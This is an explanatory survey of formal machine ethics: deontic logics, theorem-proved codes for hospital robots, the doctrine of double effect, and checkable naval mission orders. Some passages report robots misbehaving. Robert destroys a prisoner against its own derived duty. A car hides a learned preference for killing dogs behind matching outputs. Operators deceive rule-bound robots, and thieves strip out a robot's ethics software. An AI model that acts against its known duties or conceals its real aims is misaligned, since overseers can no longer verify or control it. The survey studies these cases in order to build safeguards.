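Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, illustrate the logic with two cyclists, Jade and Kai, who are riding towards each other in Britain. Each can keep left or right, and they collide if one keeps left and the other right. Neither cyclist alone can ensure that they avoid a collision, so neither has a duty to ensure it. Traffic law gives each a duty to keep left, and if both comply, they pass safely. If a list of forbidden conditions contained only collisions, neither cyclist could work out from it which side to keep to.

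Some oddities of standard deontic logic remain, such as Ross's paradox, which Murakami discusses: the duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. The same inference holds for Oᵢ because Horty's operator is a normal modal operator, as the abstract of his *Agency and obligation* states. This is harmless if a robot's planner works from the original rule, but it would be dangerous if the planner treated every derived duty as a task, because the robot could satisfy the derived duty by burning the letter.

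### Two patients, two robots and four codes

Bringsjord and colleagues set their example in 2020, then 14 years away. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover, and robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. R1 could harm its patient by switching off the life support without authorisation, to provide organs for five people who will otherwise die. R2 could harm its patient by delaying the drug to save the hospital money.

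People are considering four ethical codes for the robots. J is a harsh utilitarian code that tells R1 to switch off the life support, and J\* adds a duty for R2 to delay the drug. O is closer to common sense and tells R2 not to delay the drug. O\* adds a duty for R1 not to switch off the life support. (The codes called O have nothing to do with the operator O.)

The designers also rank the four possible outcomes:

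| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 maintains life support** | Best | Bad |
| **R1 ends life support** | Very bad | Worst |

They then ask the theorem prover, for each code in turn, whether the best outcome follows. The proof for O\* is short:

1. Suppose that O\* is in force.
2. O\* gives R1 the duty not to end life support: O₁¬term.
3. O\* includes O, which gives R2 the duty not to delay the drug: O₂¬delay.
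4. The robots fulfil their duties, so E₁¬term and E₂¬delay.
5. By the ranking, that combination is the best outcome.

For the other three codes the answer is no. J\* leads to the worst outcome. J has R1 end life support and leaves R2 free, so the result is very bad or worst. Under O, R2 gives the drug but R1 has no duty, so the best outcome is possible but not guaranteed. This last answer is probably the most useful of the four, because O contains nothing objectionable and someone reading it rule by rule might miss that it leaves the life support unprotected.

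The group built the logic into Athena, a system by Arkoudas in which people and automated provers construct proofs together. They wanted proofs in a style called natural deduction, which resembles the way mathematicians argue, so that hospital staff could read an English version. They also described how readers could check the result with an ordinary first-order prover, by encoding "ought" as a function and adding a predicate T for "is a theorem". The rule for R1 under O\* then becomes

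O-star ==> T(o(r1, n(term)))

where n means "not".

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, redid the example in standard deontic logic, without STIT operators. They treated each robot's action as a true-or-false statement and again found that only O\* secures the best outcome. The hospital case therefore doesn't need a logic of agency. Such a logic would matter if, say, R1 had a duty concerning R2's patient, because the reasoning would then have to cover what R1 could achieve without R2's cooperation.

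### What the proof takes for granted

Bringsjord and colleagues say engineers can establish trust in software by testing it on many cases or by proving that it will behave as expected. Software that passes every test can still fail on the next case, so the group prefers proof, which they call "perhaps the single most effective tool at our disposal for establishing trust". Their argument is sound, but a proof justifies trust in its conclusion only if its premises can be trusted, and several premises of the hospital proof are claims about the world.

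Step 4 is the largest of them. The published premise is that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that p, then it sees to it that p. The group calls these doubled duties "stringent". In the semantics that Lyon and van Berkel use, however, an agent's duties are the same whichever choice it makes at that moment. A doubled duty is therefore equivalent to a plain one, and the premise means only that the robots do whatever they ought to do.

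Bringsjord and colleagues compare this formula to a known theorem of modal logic, but the formula is not a theorem in Lyon and van Berkel's semantics. Jade is a counterexample, since she ought to keep left but can choose to ride on the right. The robots' obedience is therefore an assumption about their motors and software, which engineers have to support with the kind of testing the proof was supposed to improve on. The proof would still be correct if each robot independently failed in its duty on one night in 1,000, but the best outcome would fail to occur on about two nights in 1,000.

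Furbach and colleagues do not need this assumption, but they prove only that the best outcome ought to happen, not that it will. This follows because their prover shows that O\* contradicts the statement that anything other than the best outcome is permissible.

The prover also treats "best" and "worst" as labels with no meaning, so it has no basis for preferring one to the other. Horty's own method would use the ranking to derive the duties. If R2 gives the drug, R1 gets the best outcome by maintaining life support and a very bad one by ending it. If R2 delays, R1 gets a bad outcome by maintaining life support and the worst by ending it. Maintaining life support is better whatever R2 does, so R1 ought to do it. The same reasoning gives R2 the duty to deliver the drug, and these are exactly the duties in O\*.

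So the prover selects O\* because people labelled its result "best". The scenario includes five patients waiting for organs, but the ranking doesn't count them. A harsh utilitarian who counted them and also valued the savings on the drug could label the opposite corner of the table "best", and the prover would then select J\*. Bringsjord and colleagues say that they take no side between ethical theories and that people must choose the code. But those people can use the test only to check whether a code produces the outcome they already wanted.

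The proof also makes assumptions about what the robots can do. If the two robots share a lift and both need it in the same minute, either can reach its patient in time, but not both. The independence axiom would wrongly imply that both can. The principle that "ought" implies "can" is more useful. If the fact that the drug cabinet is empty is entered into the prover, it can show, before R2 sets off, that R2 cannot fulfil its duty.

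Being able to do something is also different from knowing how. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) discusses puzzles by Horty about an agent who wins €10 by betting correctly on a hidden coin. In one, the agent knows that it ought to win, because one of the available bets will succeed, but it doesn't know which. R2 would be in the same position with two unlabelled vials, one of which contains the painkiller. In Horty's basic logic, R2 can deliver the right drug because one of its choices does so.

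If the prover cannot determine whether an action is permissible, the robot must stop and wait for people to decide. In intensive care, waiting can itself cause harm. While R2 waits for a ruling on the painkiller, it delays giving the drug, and O and O\* forbid that delay.

Even the translation into English can introduce errors. In the 2006 paper, the formula for J\* gives the duty to delay the drug to R2, but the English explanation beside it gives it to R1. The slip is trivial in a paper but would be serious in a hospital, where the staff would read only the English.

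Bringsjord's group recognised some of these limits. Their method requires robots to do only what is permissible, but it does not specify what a robot should do after a person has failed in a duty. They illustrate this with Chisholm's puzzle, using a surgeon who ought to operate and ought to tell the patient so, but who does not operate. The remedy from the Bochum example does not work here because Murakami's logic covers only a single moment. The group later developed logics with time and intentions. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord added that ethical control will be "at best dangerously brittle" unless engineers build it into the operating system. Otherwise, a proof about R1's ethical module would offer little protection if another program could switch off the life support directly.

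### How long a proof can take

A logic is decidable if some algorithm can determine in finite time whether any given formula is valid. Standard deontic logic is decidable, and Furbach and Schon (2014), in *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, note that programs can translate it into decidable parts of first-order logic and use existing provers. Murakami proved that her system is decidable too. In her proof, she showed that any consistent formula has a finite model in which every outcome has a value of 0 or 1. The logic's general theorems therefore never depend on finer grades such as "bad" and "very bad".

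Decidable problems can still be very slow to solve. Lyon and van Berkel report that, for STIT without obligations, deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete with one agent, like many scheduling problems that software often handles well in practice. With several agents it is NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time. These are worst cases, and a small hospital code may take far less time. But Bringsjord and colleagues defended the speed of their method partly by estimating that a robot would need at most four million formulas, and the number of formulas alone is a poor guide to how long a proof will take.

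The original Athena program could check a proof but had no proof-search procedure that was guaranteed to stop. Nineteen years later, Lyon and van Berkel published the first such procedure for these logics. It returns either a proof or a counter-model, which is a situation in which the formula is false. For code O, a counter-model would show R2 giving the drug on time while R1 switches off the life support, so a designer could see what the code is missing. Lyon and van Berkel describe three uses for the procedure: finding an agent's duties in a given situation, checking whether a planned choice complies with them, and checking whether the agent can still fulfil all of them together.

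More expressive rules are harder to compute with. Bringsjord and colleagues point out that even Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, that a robot may not harm a human being, needs the phrase "for every robot and every human", which the hospital logic cannot express. Full first-order logic can express it, but no algorithm can determine, for every formula in that logic, whether it is valid. A hospital with a fixed list of robots and patients could avoid the problem by writing a separate formula for each robot and patient, but its rule book would be much longer.

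Furbach and colleagues found that Hyper took about 2.6 seconds on the hospital example in standard deontic logic, and another program, Pellet, took 2.5. Newer computers would be faster, but a controller that updates ten times a second would go through about 25 cycles in that time. The example also has only two robots, with one questionable action each. Lyon and van Berkel accept that such methods may not suit decisions that a machine must make quickly. The methods fit better before a mission, when people can still change a code that leaves the life support unprotected.

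## Robots that reason about intentions

After the hospital example, Bringsjord's group built a logic that represents both time and purposes, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). The group started with a logic of events and their effects and added operators for belief, knowledge, intention and obligation. Intention matters in war because much of the ethics of killing depends on whether an attacker intends a death or only foresees it.

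### Events start and stop facts

The event calculus is a set of axioms about change. A fluent is a fact that can be true at one time and false at another, such as "the prisoner is in the cell". The main statements are:

- happens(e, t): event e happens at time t.
- initiates(e, f, t): if e happens at t, it makes fluent f true.
- terminates(e, f, t): if e happens at t, it makes f false.
- holds(f, t): f is true at t.
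- clipped(t₁, f, t₂): some event makes f false between t₁ and t₂.

One rule connects them:

happens(e, t₁) ∧ initiates(e, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬clipped(t₁, f, t₂) → holds(f, t₂)

Once an event has made a fact true, in other words, the fact stays true until another event ends it.

This rule deals with the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. Suppose a robot locks a prisoner in a cell, walks to the gate and then radios headquarters. The prisoner is obviously still in the cell, but in ordinary logic that doesn't follow. A programmer would have to add that walking does not release prisoners, that radioing does not release them either, and so on for every pair of action and fact. With 50 actions and 200 facts, that could mean nearly 10,000 extra statements. In the event calculus the programmer lists only what each action changes:

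1. At time 1, locking the door initiates "prisoner in cell".
2. At time 2, walking terminates "robot at cell" and initiates "robot at gate".
3. At time 3, radioing initiates "headquarters informed".

No event has clipped "prisoner in cell", so it still holds at time 4.

The program has to treat its record of relevant events as complete. If a new entry shows that a guard opened the cell at time 2, the program withdraws the conclusion. Arkin's governor avoids this problem by recomputing its evidence whenever the controller proposes an attack, but it loses track of anything its sensors can no longer detect. A robot using the event calculus keeps that information, but can go on using it after it is out of date. If the robot recorded a school as empty on Monday, it will still treat the school as empty on Friday unless somebody reports that patients have moved in.

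### Beliefs, intentions and duties

DCEC's operators take an agent, a time and a statement. K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows φ at time t, and B, D and I work the same way for belief, desire and intention. The obligation operator also takes a situation, so O(a, t, φ, χ) means that in situation φ, a ought to make χ true. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, report that this form prevents the standard contradictions of deontic logic.

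Statements about minds need special handling. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but not that Moe is the killer. If a program treats "knows" as an ordinary relation, it can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective both does and does not know that Moe is the killer. The group's theorem prover, ShadowProver, avoids this by replacing each such statement with a single symbol, so that the ordinary first-order prover working on the rest can't substitute names inside it.

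Under the calculus's rules, an agent knows whatever it perceives, and whatever it knows is true, so perception never errs. If a programmer recorded a classifier's output as the perception that a man is a combatant, the prover could conclude that he is one. Recording the output as a belief would be safer. The 2017 version also could not represent uncertainty. *Strength Factors* (2017) added that ability to the same family of logics.

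### The doctrine of double effect, clause by clause

Two air crews might drop the same bomb on the same munitions factory, knowing that it will kill civilians next door, but one wants to destroy the factory while the other wants to terrify the population and is using the factory as a pretext. The doctrine of double effect may excuse the first crew but never the second. Similarly, the law allows some incidental civilian deaths but bans attacks whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Arkin's governor uses Walzer's stricter idea of double intention when it picks a weapon, but it has no record of why anyone wants the attack, so it would treat the two crews alike.

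Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, with money from the US Office of Naval Research, turned the doctrine into checks that a theorem prover can run.

| Clause | Formal check |
|---|---|
| The action is not forbidden | The prover cannot derive a duty to refrain from it |
| The good outweighs the bad by more than a margin γ | The net utility of the action's effects, up to a time horizon H, exceeds γ |
| The agent intends the good effects | The prover can derive an intention to bring about at least one of them |
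| The agent does not intend the bad effects | The prover cannot derive an intention to bring about any of them |
| The bad effects are not a means to the good ones | The prover can show this for every pair of bad and good effects |
| The agent would rather not face the situation, and the action is unavoidable | None, because it requires reasoning about what would have happened otherwise |

The printed formula for the first clause has one negation too many. Read literally, it allows an expressly forbidden action and rejects an expressly permitted one. The corrected formula still permits actions by default. It also requires the software to establish that no proof of a duty exists, and a prover that runs out of time has not established this. A cautious designer would make the robot hold fire when the prover times out.

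For the second clause, let μ(f, y) be the utility of fluent f at time y. The check is

Σ from y = t+1 to H of [Σ μ(f, y) for each f the action starts − Σ μ(f, y) for each f it stops] > γ

The margin γ is a fixed amount, not a ratio. If each life counts as 1 and γ is 0.5, an action that kills 1,000 people to save 1,001 passes. The clause is therefore a poor substitute for the legal rule of proportionality.

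To check the clause about means, the prover deletes every formula that mentions the people or objects in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means to it.

### Two trolley cases in about four seconds

The researchers tested their version on two dilemmas that psychologists had put to human subjects. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In the first, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can push that person in front of the trolley, which kills him and stops it. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5. The agent starts with an explicit duty to save the two people.

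Switching passes but pushing fails, which matches most people's judgement. The results differ only because of the clause about means. If the prover deletes the single person, the trolley in the switching case still leaves the first track and the two people live, but in the pushing case nothing stops the trolley.

| Step | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate events without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
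| Simulate events with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Check the clause about means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

Checking prohibition and intention took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together, for a total of about 4.2 seconds. Like the hospital proofs, this is too slow for a control loop, even though each case had fewer than 40 background formulas. In 2019, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler were still sketching an algorithm to automate part of the calculus (*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*).

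The utility formula produces these results only if it is read charitably, as comparing the action with doing nothing. As written, it counts only facts that the action itself starts or stops. Switching a trolley does not bring anyone back to life, so the two people it saves add nothing to the sum. The action can more sensibly be compared with doing nothing, which the researchers simulated separately. Switching then reduces the deaths from two to one, a gain of 1 at every later moment.

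Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of a means "far from perfect", and a military example shows why. Suppose a civilian drives an ammunition truck onto a bridge and a drone destroys the truck. If the prover deletes every formula that mentions the driver, it also deletes the fact that he drove the truck onto the bridge. In the resulting scenario, the drone misses the truck, so the definition counts the driver's death as a means of destroying it, even though the attacker would have been just as satisfied with an empty truck.

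The prover also checks each action separately. If a bomb that would kill ten bystanders and a missile that would kill one both pass, nothing in the checks favours the missile. The clause requiring an action to be unavoidable would rule out the bomb, but nobody has formalised it.

The philosopher Frances Kamm's more lenient doctrine of triple effect allows harm to serve as a means as long as the agent does not intend it. In this formalisation, that amounts to dropping the check on means. The prover found no intention to kill the man, even though the agent pushed him under a trolley. The push failed only the check on means, so the doctrine of triple effect would permit it.

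### A robot that takes revenge

Akrasia is the philosophers' term for acting against one's own judgement, as when someone who knows they should stop drinking orders another round. In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (2014), Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues argue that only persons can suffer from it fully, but that a badly engineered robot could have an "intellectual" version. Such a robot believes it ought to do one thing but desires to do another, and knows it cannot do both. It acts on the desire and later believes it should have acted differently.

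The researchers' example is Robert, a small humanoid robot that enemy "sparkbots" once knocked over and damaged. Robert has orders to detain any sparkbot it finds. It captures one, proves that it ought not to destroy a prisoner, and destroys the prisoner anyway. In a second run, an ethics layer connected to the operating system prevents this. The researchers blame the combination of two modules that were each harmless on their own. Robert began as a rescue robot with a module for self-defence, and its handlers later added one for managing detainees.

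*Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) reproduces the formal definition, which includes a test of whether the desire caused the action. The prover must be able to derive the action when the desire is among its premises, but not when the desire is missing.

DCEC is a poor model of human akrasia. Its rules imply that an agent that correctly believes it has a duty in its present situation intends to comply, and then does what it intends. The hospital proof had to assume this obedience, but here it follows from the rules, so a robot that breaks a duty it correctly recognises has a contradictory set of formulas. Engineers can still look for such contradictions before they install a new module. The demonstration doesn't show how likely these conflicts are, because the researchers wrote the desire for revenge into the scenario.

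### Ethics in the operating system

In their chapter on operating systems, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine terrorists who steal a NATO robot and delete its ethics software, which runs as an ordinary program. They compare such software to a car's speed limiter, which an owner can disable with instructions from the internet. They propose instead an "ethical substrate", a layer of the operating system between the sensors and motors and all higher-level programs. It would check every planned action and, ideally, every change to the robot's modules.

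Their worked example is a nursing robot with a newly installed empathy module:

1. The empathy module gives the robot a duty to take care of its patient's needs.
2. An information module reports that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any.
3. The robot knows that meeting this need means giving the patient money, which it can get only by selling drugs or by some legal activity.
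4. Selling drugs is illegal, and the robot's designers have forbidden illegal acts.

Each module passes a check on its own. When the substrate combines all the formulas, a standard theorem prover finds the contradiction.

Someone still has to decide how to resolve an inconsistency. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest rejecting the new module or finding the smallest set of changes that restores consistency. But deleting the ban on illegal acts and deleting the duty to meet the patient's needs each count as one change, so counting changes gives no reason to keep the ban. The repair procedure would therefore need protected rules, much like the two-key lock on the governor's laws of war.

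The group also could not yet build what it proposed. It had no operating-system access to medical or military robots, and its own system consulted the ethical logics only when a fast first layer flagged a situation as ethically charged, so any situation that layer missed would never reach the slower reasoning. The substrate might stop a careless hospital technician from bypassing the rules, but a thief with enough skill and physical access could replace the whole operating system. Protecting a stolen robot would therefore also require secure hardware.

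### What it takes to obey one simple rule

Even a substrate that nobody can bypass must be able to interpret what it checks. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs works through a thought experiment in which a single rule forbids a robot to knock down any tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The operator wants the red tower knocked down, but it belongs to somebody else.

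- The first robot refuses the order "knock down the red tower". The operator tells it to go straight ahead, and it drives into the tower because it has no rule linking movement to destruction.
- Its successor can predict the collision but believes everything it hears. The operator says that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green.
- A third robot trusts its own sensors. The operator says that the owner has given the tower away.
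- A fourth stops believing the operator after any unethical order. It resists every trick, but an honest user who mixed up two towers can no longer correct the mistake.

The first failure involves a part of the frame problem that the persistence rule does not solve. Under the rule, a programmer does not have to list what an action leaves unchanged, but must still list what it changes, including a green tower toppling into the red one. Even with a complete list, the robot could spend all its time checking remote consequences.

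The later failures require a model of the operator's mind. To tell malice from confusion, Briggs's robot must work out whether the operator knows the rule, knows that the order will destroy the tower, and still wants the robot to obey. DCEC can express these questions by nesting its modal operators, as in B(robot, t, K(operator, t, φ)), but to answer them the robot needs evidence about a person who may be lying. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, consider a related problem, in which an artificial agent must make an ethical decision based on conflicting reports from other agents.

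An armed robot would face the same tricks, with worse consequences. A governor that blocks an attack on a hospital offers little protection if an operator can falsely tell it that the patients have left.

### Judging an action together with its reason

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on maxims that they could will as universal laws. A maxim pairs an action with a purpose, and Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, writes this pair as For(action, purpose). His logic applies "permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory" to the pair, whereas the deontic logics in the hospital example apply them to the action alone.

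In his first example, Karli plans to get travel money from Jan by promising falsely to repay it. The test runs as follows:

1. The maxim is For(Karli makes Jan a false promise, Karli has travel money).
2. Replacing the names with variables gives a universal law: everyone who wants travel money makes somebody a false promise.
3. Background facts state that somebody else wants travel money, that a promise brings in money only if the hearer believes it, and that people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones.
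4. Under the universal law, nobody would believe Karli, so her promise would not get her the money. But acting on her maxim implies that it would.
5. This is a contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible.

By the same reasoning, it would be wrong for a robot to fake a surrender to ambush its enemy, because the trick works only while soldiers trust that surrenders are real. The laws of war also ban such ambushes.

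Purposes let the logic distinguish cases that a plain ban on harm would treat alike. A murderer who cuts a rival candidate to get a job fails the test because, if every candidate did the same, others would be trying to murder him too. A surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save her life passes because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did this.

Olson's treatment of duty is less convincing. He proves that Karli may not refuse all help to others for the sake of leisure, and derives a duty from this. By his definitions, the duty is to help somebody *in order to have leisure time*, which is an odd result for a logic meant to capture acting for the right reasons.

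The verdicts also depend heavily on the background facts. People go on believing promises even though some people lie, and Olson acknowledges that he needs ways to express "few" and "most". His logic also takes each maxim as given, so the murder might pass if someone described it as destroying a collection of cells.

Hooker and Kim describe a similar loophole in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. An ambulance driver uses the siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. His plan passes the test when it is described that narrowly, because the situation is so rare that every driver in it could misuse the siren without provoking a crackdown. The plan fails if he really wants to be on time for anything important. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is still true of the agent's reasoning.

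### Does "intends" describe anything in the machine?

That requirement assumes there is a fact about what the agent's reasons are. In the trolley program, the intention to save two people exists because a programmer entered a duty and a rule converted it into an intention. The program has no other aims that could conflict with the formula. The proof that the agent does not intend the third person's death therefore shows little more than that nobody wrote such an intention into the program.

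The word "intention" fits a planner better. A classical planner starts from an explicit goal and searches for actions that reach it, so changing the goal changes the plan. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* reports Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz's view that a robot would display intentional action if it gathered information and used it to act in accordance with its goals. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks that killing for the right reasons requires a conscious mind.

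Intentions are hardest to verify in learned controllers. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs. The cars have the same options and utility function, but only the other car acts within the doctrine of double effect. To tell them apart, an inspector needs access to each car's intentions. The researchers conclude that nobody can verify a complete black box, and that asking it what it intends means trusting its answer.

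Hooker and Kim avoid the difficulty by treating the human programmer as the agent, so the machine's rules must be ones a person could ethically give it. This works for a drone with hand-written targeting rules, but less well for a controller that learned its preferences in training, because its programmers may not know what those preferences are.

Engineers could still gather evidence by adapting the test for akrasia. If a drone flies the same attack after someone deletes "destroy the radar" from its goals, that formula did not describe what guided the attack. Engineers could also add an identical radar with nobody near it in simulation. If the controller keeps choosing the radar beside the crowd, something other than the goal of destroying a radar is probably guiding its choice.

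## Naval mission orders that can be tested exhaustively

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in Monterey, California, leave the ethical reasoning to people, because a robot's written orders are easier to inspect than its intentions. They write a mission as a short list of phases and specify what the robot does next for each way a phase can end. A person then checks the possible sequences before launch. Don Brutzman, Robert McGhee and their colleagues developed the approach over three decades, mainly for unmanned submarines and ships.

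### A robot organised like a submarine crew

The group's software design, the Rational Behavior Model, dates from 1993. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) compare the model's three levels with the crew of a submarine.

| Level | Counterpart on a submarine | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Commanding officer | Selects the next phase of the mission |
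| Tactical | Officers of the watch | Carries out a phase, such as searching an area, and tracks the surroundings |
| Execution | Junior crew | Moves the rudder, diving planes and propellers in real time |

This resembles the three-layer architecture that Gat described, except that the top level does no planning. It receives a report of how the last phase ended and looks up the next phase in orders that people wrote. It does not represent position or continuous time.

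The group first tried something closer to Bringsjord's method. Phoenix was a six-foot unmanned submarine that the school tested at sea in the mid-1990s. The top level of its software was written in Prolog, a programming language that answers queries by proving them from rules and facts, and Phoenix carried out its mission as a side effect of proving that it could reach its goals. It completed all its missions in the water, but the group had no way to show beforehand that it would. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) write that nobody can, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. For Phoenix's successor, Aries, the group switched to a finite state machine, which has a fixed list of states and a fixed next state for each outcome, so they could check its missions by going through every possible outcome.

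### Five phases and 57 paths

The group's standard example is a submarine that searches two areas, takes an environmental sample and meets another vehicle. Each phase ends when it succeeds, when it fails, or when the robot is about to break a constraint. The group variously calls this third outcome an exception, a constraint or a violation. The table gives the number of the phase that follows each outcome.

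| Phase | After success | After failure | Before a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Take a sample in area A | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3. Search area B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 4. Meet the second vehicle | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5. Return for recovery | Mission complete | Abort | Abort |

The last column follows the group's later test logs, apart from the entries for phases 2 and 3, which are illustrative.

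The number of paths is easiest to count from the end. Let Nₖ be the number of ways the mission can continue from the start of phase k. With only success and failure:

N₅ = 2, N₄ = 2N₅ = 4, N₃ = 2N₄ = 8, N₂ = N₃ + N₅ = 10, N₁ = N₂ + N₃ = 18

With the third outcome:

N₅ = 3, N₄ = 3N₅ = 9, N₃ = 2N₄ + N₅ = 21, N₂ = N₃ + 2N₅ = 27, N₁ = N₂ + N₃ + N₄ = 57

To test the orders, a person plays the part of the vehicle. The program outputs "Search Area A!", the tester types how the search ended, and the program outputs the next phase. One officer could test all 57 paths in a day.

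The table's 15 entries determine every path, but checking the entries alone is not enough, because a whole path can have a problem that no single entry shows. For example, if the search of area A fails, the submarine still goes to meet the second vehicle, but without a sample. If the meeting is meant for handing over the sample, the trip is pointless and may give away both vehicles' positions.

The tester also has to notice when something is wrong. One rule in the 2013 paper sends the submarine to goal 4, the meeting, if it cannot search area A ethically. In the test log printed with the rule, the program goes on to area B instead. The cause may just be a change in numbering, but the program cannot determine which version the commander wanted.

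The method depends on missions being short. If every phase leads to the next whatever happens, n phases produce 3ⁿ paths, so ten phases produce 59,049. Designers can reduce the number of paths by grouping several steps into one phase, as the group recommends for clarity. But if they move the decisions between those steps down to the tactical level, the exhaustive test no longer covers those decisions.

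### Adding a constraint and a human decision

One constraint in the example requires the submarine to stay at least 1,000 metres from shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep during the first four phases. The tactical level monitors compliance continuously. If it predicts a breach, it ends the phase, and the strategic level looks up what to do next.

In 2013, the group still treated a violation as an ordinary failure. Under that scheme, a submarine that had to leave area A to avoid shipping would have gone on to area B, as if it had searched area A and found nothing. With a separate outcome for violations, it can skip both searches and go to the meeting. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) explain in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* that an imminent violation often calls for a different next step from a failure.

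Each constraint must have a yes-or-no answer, as in Arkin's governor. The main difference is that Arkin's simulated drone resumes its mission after a veto, whereas whoever writes the naval orders must choose the next phase in advance.

A human decision can be a phase too. If the commander wants to approve any sampling in area A, the mission can include an extra phase in which the submarine asks for permission. The submarine goes to phase 2 if the commander agrees, and to phase 3 if the commander refuses or doesn't answer in time. The new phase has 27 + 21 + 21 = 69 continuations, which raises the total number of paths from 57 to 99.

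A blank entry can be dangerous in a phase that requests permission to use lethal force. In the notation of *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019), if a phase has no entry for failure, the robot does whatever it would do after success. If the entry for an exception is blank, the robot follows the mission-wide default if there is one, and otherwise the entry for failure. These rules are convenient for a phase such as moving to a search area, but in a request to use lethal force, a missing entry for refusal could send the robot on to attack. An exhaustive test should catch the mistake, because the tester would type "fail" and see the attack phase come up. It would still be safer for blank entries to make the robot halt.

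### From a sailor overboard to a hospital ship

The group has designed four naval missions of increasing difficulty.

| Mission | The robot's task | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Find a sailor in the water and stay close until rescue | Keeping out of the rescuers' way |
| Lifeboat | Find and follow a lifeboat beyond the horizon | Losing contact with the ship |
| Pirates | Defend a merchant ship against small boats | Escalating to lethal force only when justified |
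| Hospital ship | Defend against an attack in port | An enemy making a friendly ship look hostile |

In the pirate mission, the robot photographs nearby boats and classifies each as friend, foe, neutral or unknown. A person must confirm the classification before the robot uses lethal force. The robot then warns the pirates by loudspeaker, lights and siren, and it needs authorisation before it attacks. During the attack, people can interrupt the robot or send it back to tracking.

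Brutzman and colleagues allow people to authorise critical steps in advance as well as in real time, so the authorisation step may not involve close human control. A robot out of radio contact could pass it using permission it received before anyone had seen the boats. Asaro argues that a person must consider each decision to kill, so he would see advance and real-time permission as very different, although both take the robot to the same next phase.

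The pirate mission also contains loops, because the robot may track, warn and reassess many times. The group originally banned loops from the strategic level so that people could test every path. Brutzman and McGhee describe the pirate mission's repetition as "algorithm restart, not unbounded looping", since people choose when to repeat a task. By 2022 the group allowed loops with time limits. A time limit ensures that the mission ends, but it may leave far too many paths to read. A loop with two possible paths, repeated 20 times, produces 2²⁰ sequences, or about a million. The pirate mission involves the most extended use of force, and its loops make it one of the hardest to test exhaustively.

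In the hospital ship mission, attackers secretly attach a device that makes the ship transmit signals like those of an enemy warship. The group compares two sets of orders for a defending swarm of robots. Under the first set, the robots detect a strong signal, move towards it and attack, sinking or damaging the hospital ship. The second set adds two phases before the attack, in which the robots identify the source and a person confirms or refuses the attack. The person refuses, and the robots look for the intruders instead.

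The comparison illustrates well why a robot should not attack on a signal alone. It is weaker evidence for the mission format, because the first set of orders has no identification step. Those orders would also be very easy to test exhaustively, and every path would run as written, so a reviewer would have to spot the missing check. The second set could fail too, if the robots misidentified the ship and the person approving the attack had only their report to go on.

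### What the mission ontology can prove

The group later added an automatic check of the orders. It uses the Mission Execution Ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, and the relations between them. The ontology is written in OWL, a standard language based on description logic. Description logics can express less than first-order logic, but a program called a reasoner can always work out what follows from a set of statements written in them.

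Each statement links two things by a relation. A Naval Postgraduate School briefing lists the following links for the first two phases of the sailor-overboard mission.

| Phase | Next on success | Next on failure | Next on violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Travel and search | Diagnose the fault | Diagnose the fault |
| Travel and search | Track the sailor | Search for the drifting sailor | Diagnose the fault |

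The ontology also contains general rules. One of them is

Mission ⊑ (= 1 startsWith.Goal)

where ⊑ means that everything of the first kind is also of the second, so every mission starts with exactly one goal. Two further relations, canExecute and canIdentify, record which goals a vehicle can carry out and which constraints it can recognise a looming breach of.

According to Brutzman and colleagues, a reasoner can use these statements to show that the vehicle is capable of every goal, that no run of the mission breaks a constraint, and that at least one run might achieve the goals. The second result is the most important, but it depends on canIdentify. Suppose a constraint requires the submarine to keep 1,000 metres from other vessels. The reasoner can show that the submarine will respond to a looming breach if somebody has entered that it can recognise one, but not that the sonar will detect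 a small wooden boat in heavy rain. The model doesn't define what counts as success, failure or a looming violation, so developers have to specify these conditions separately.

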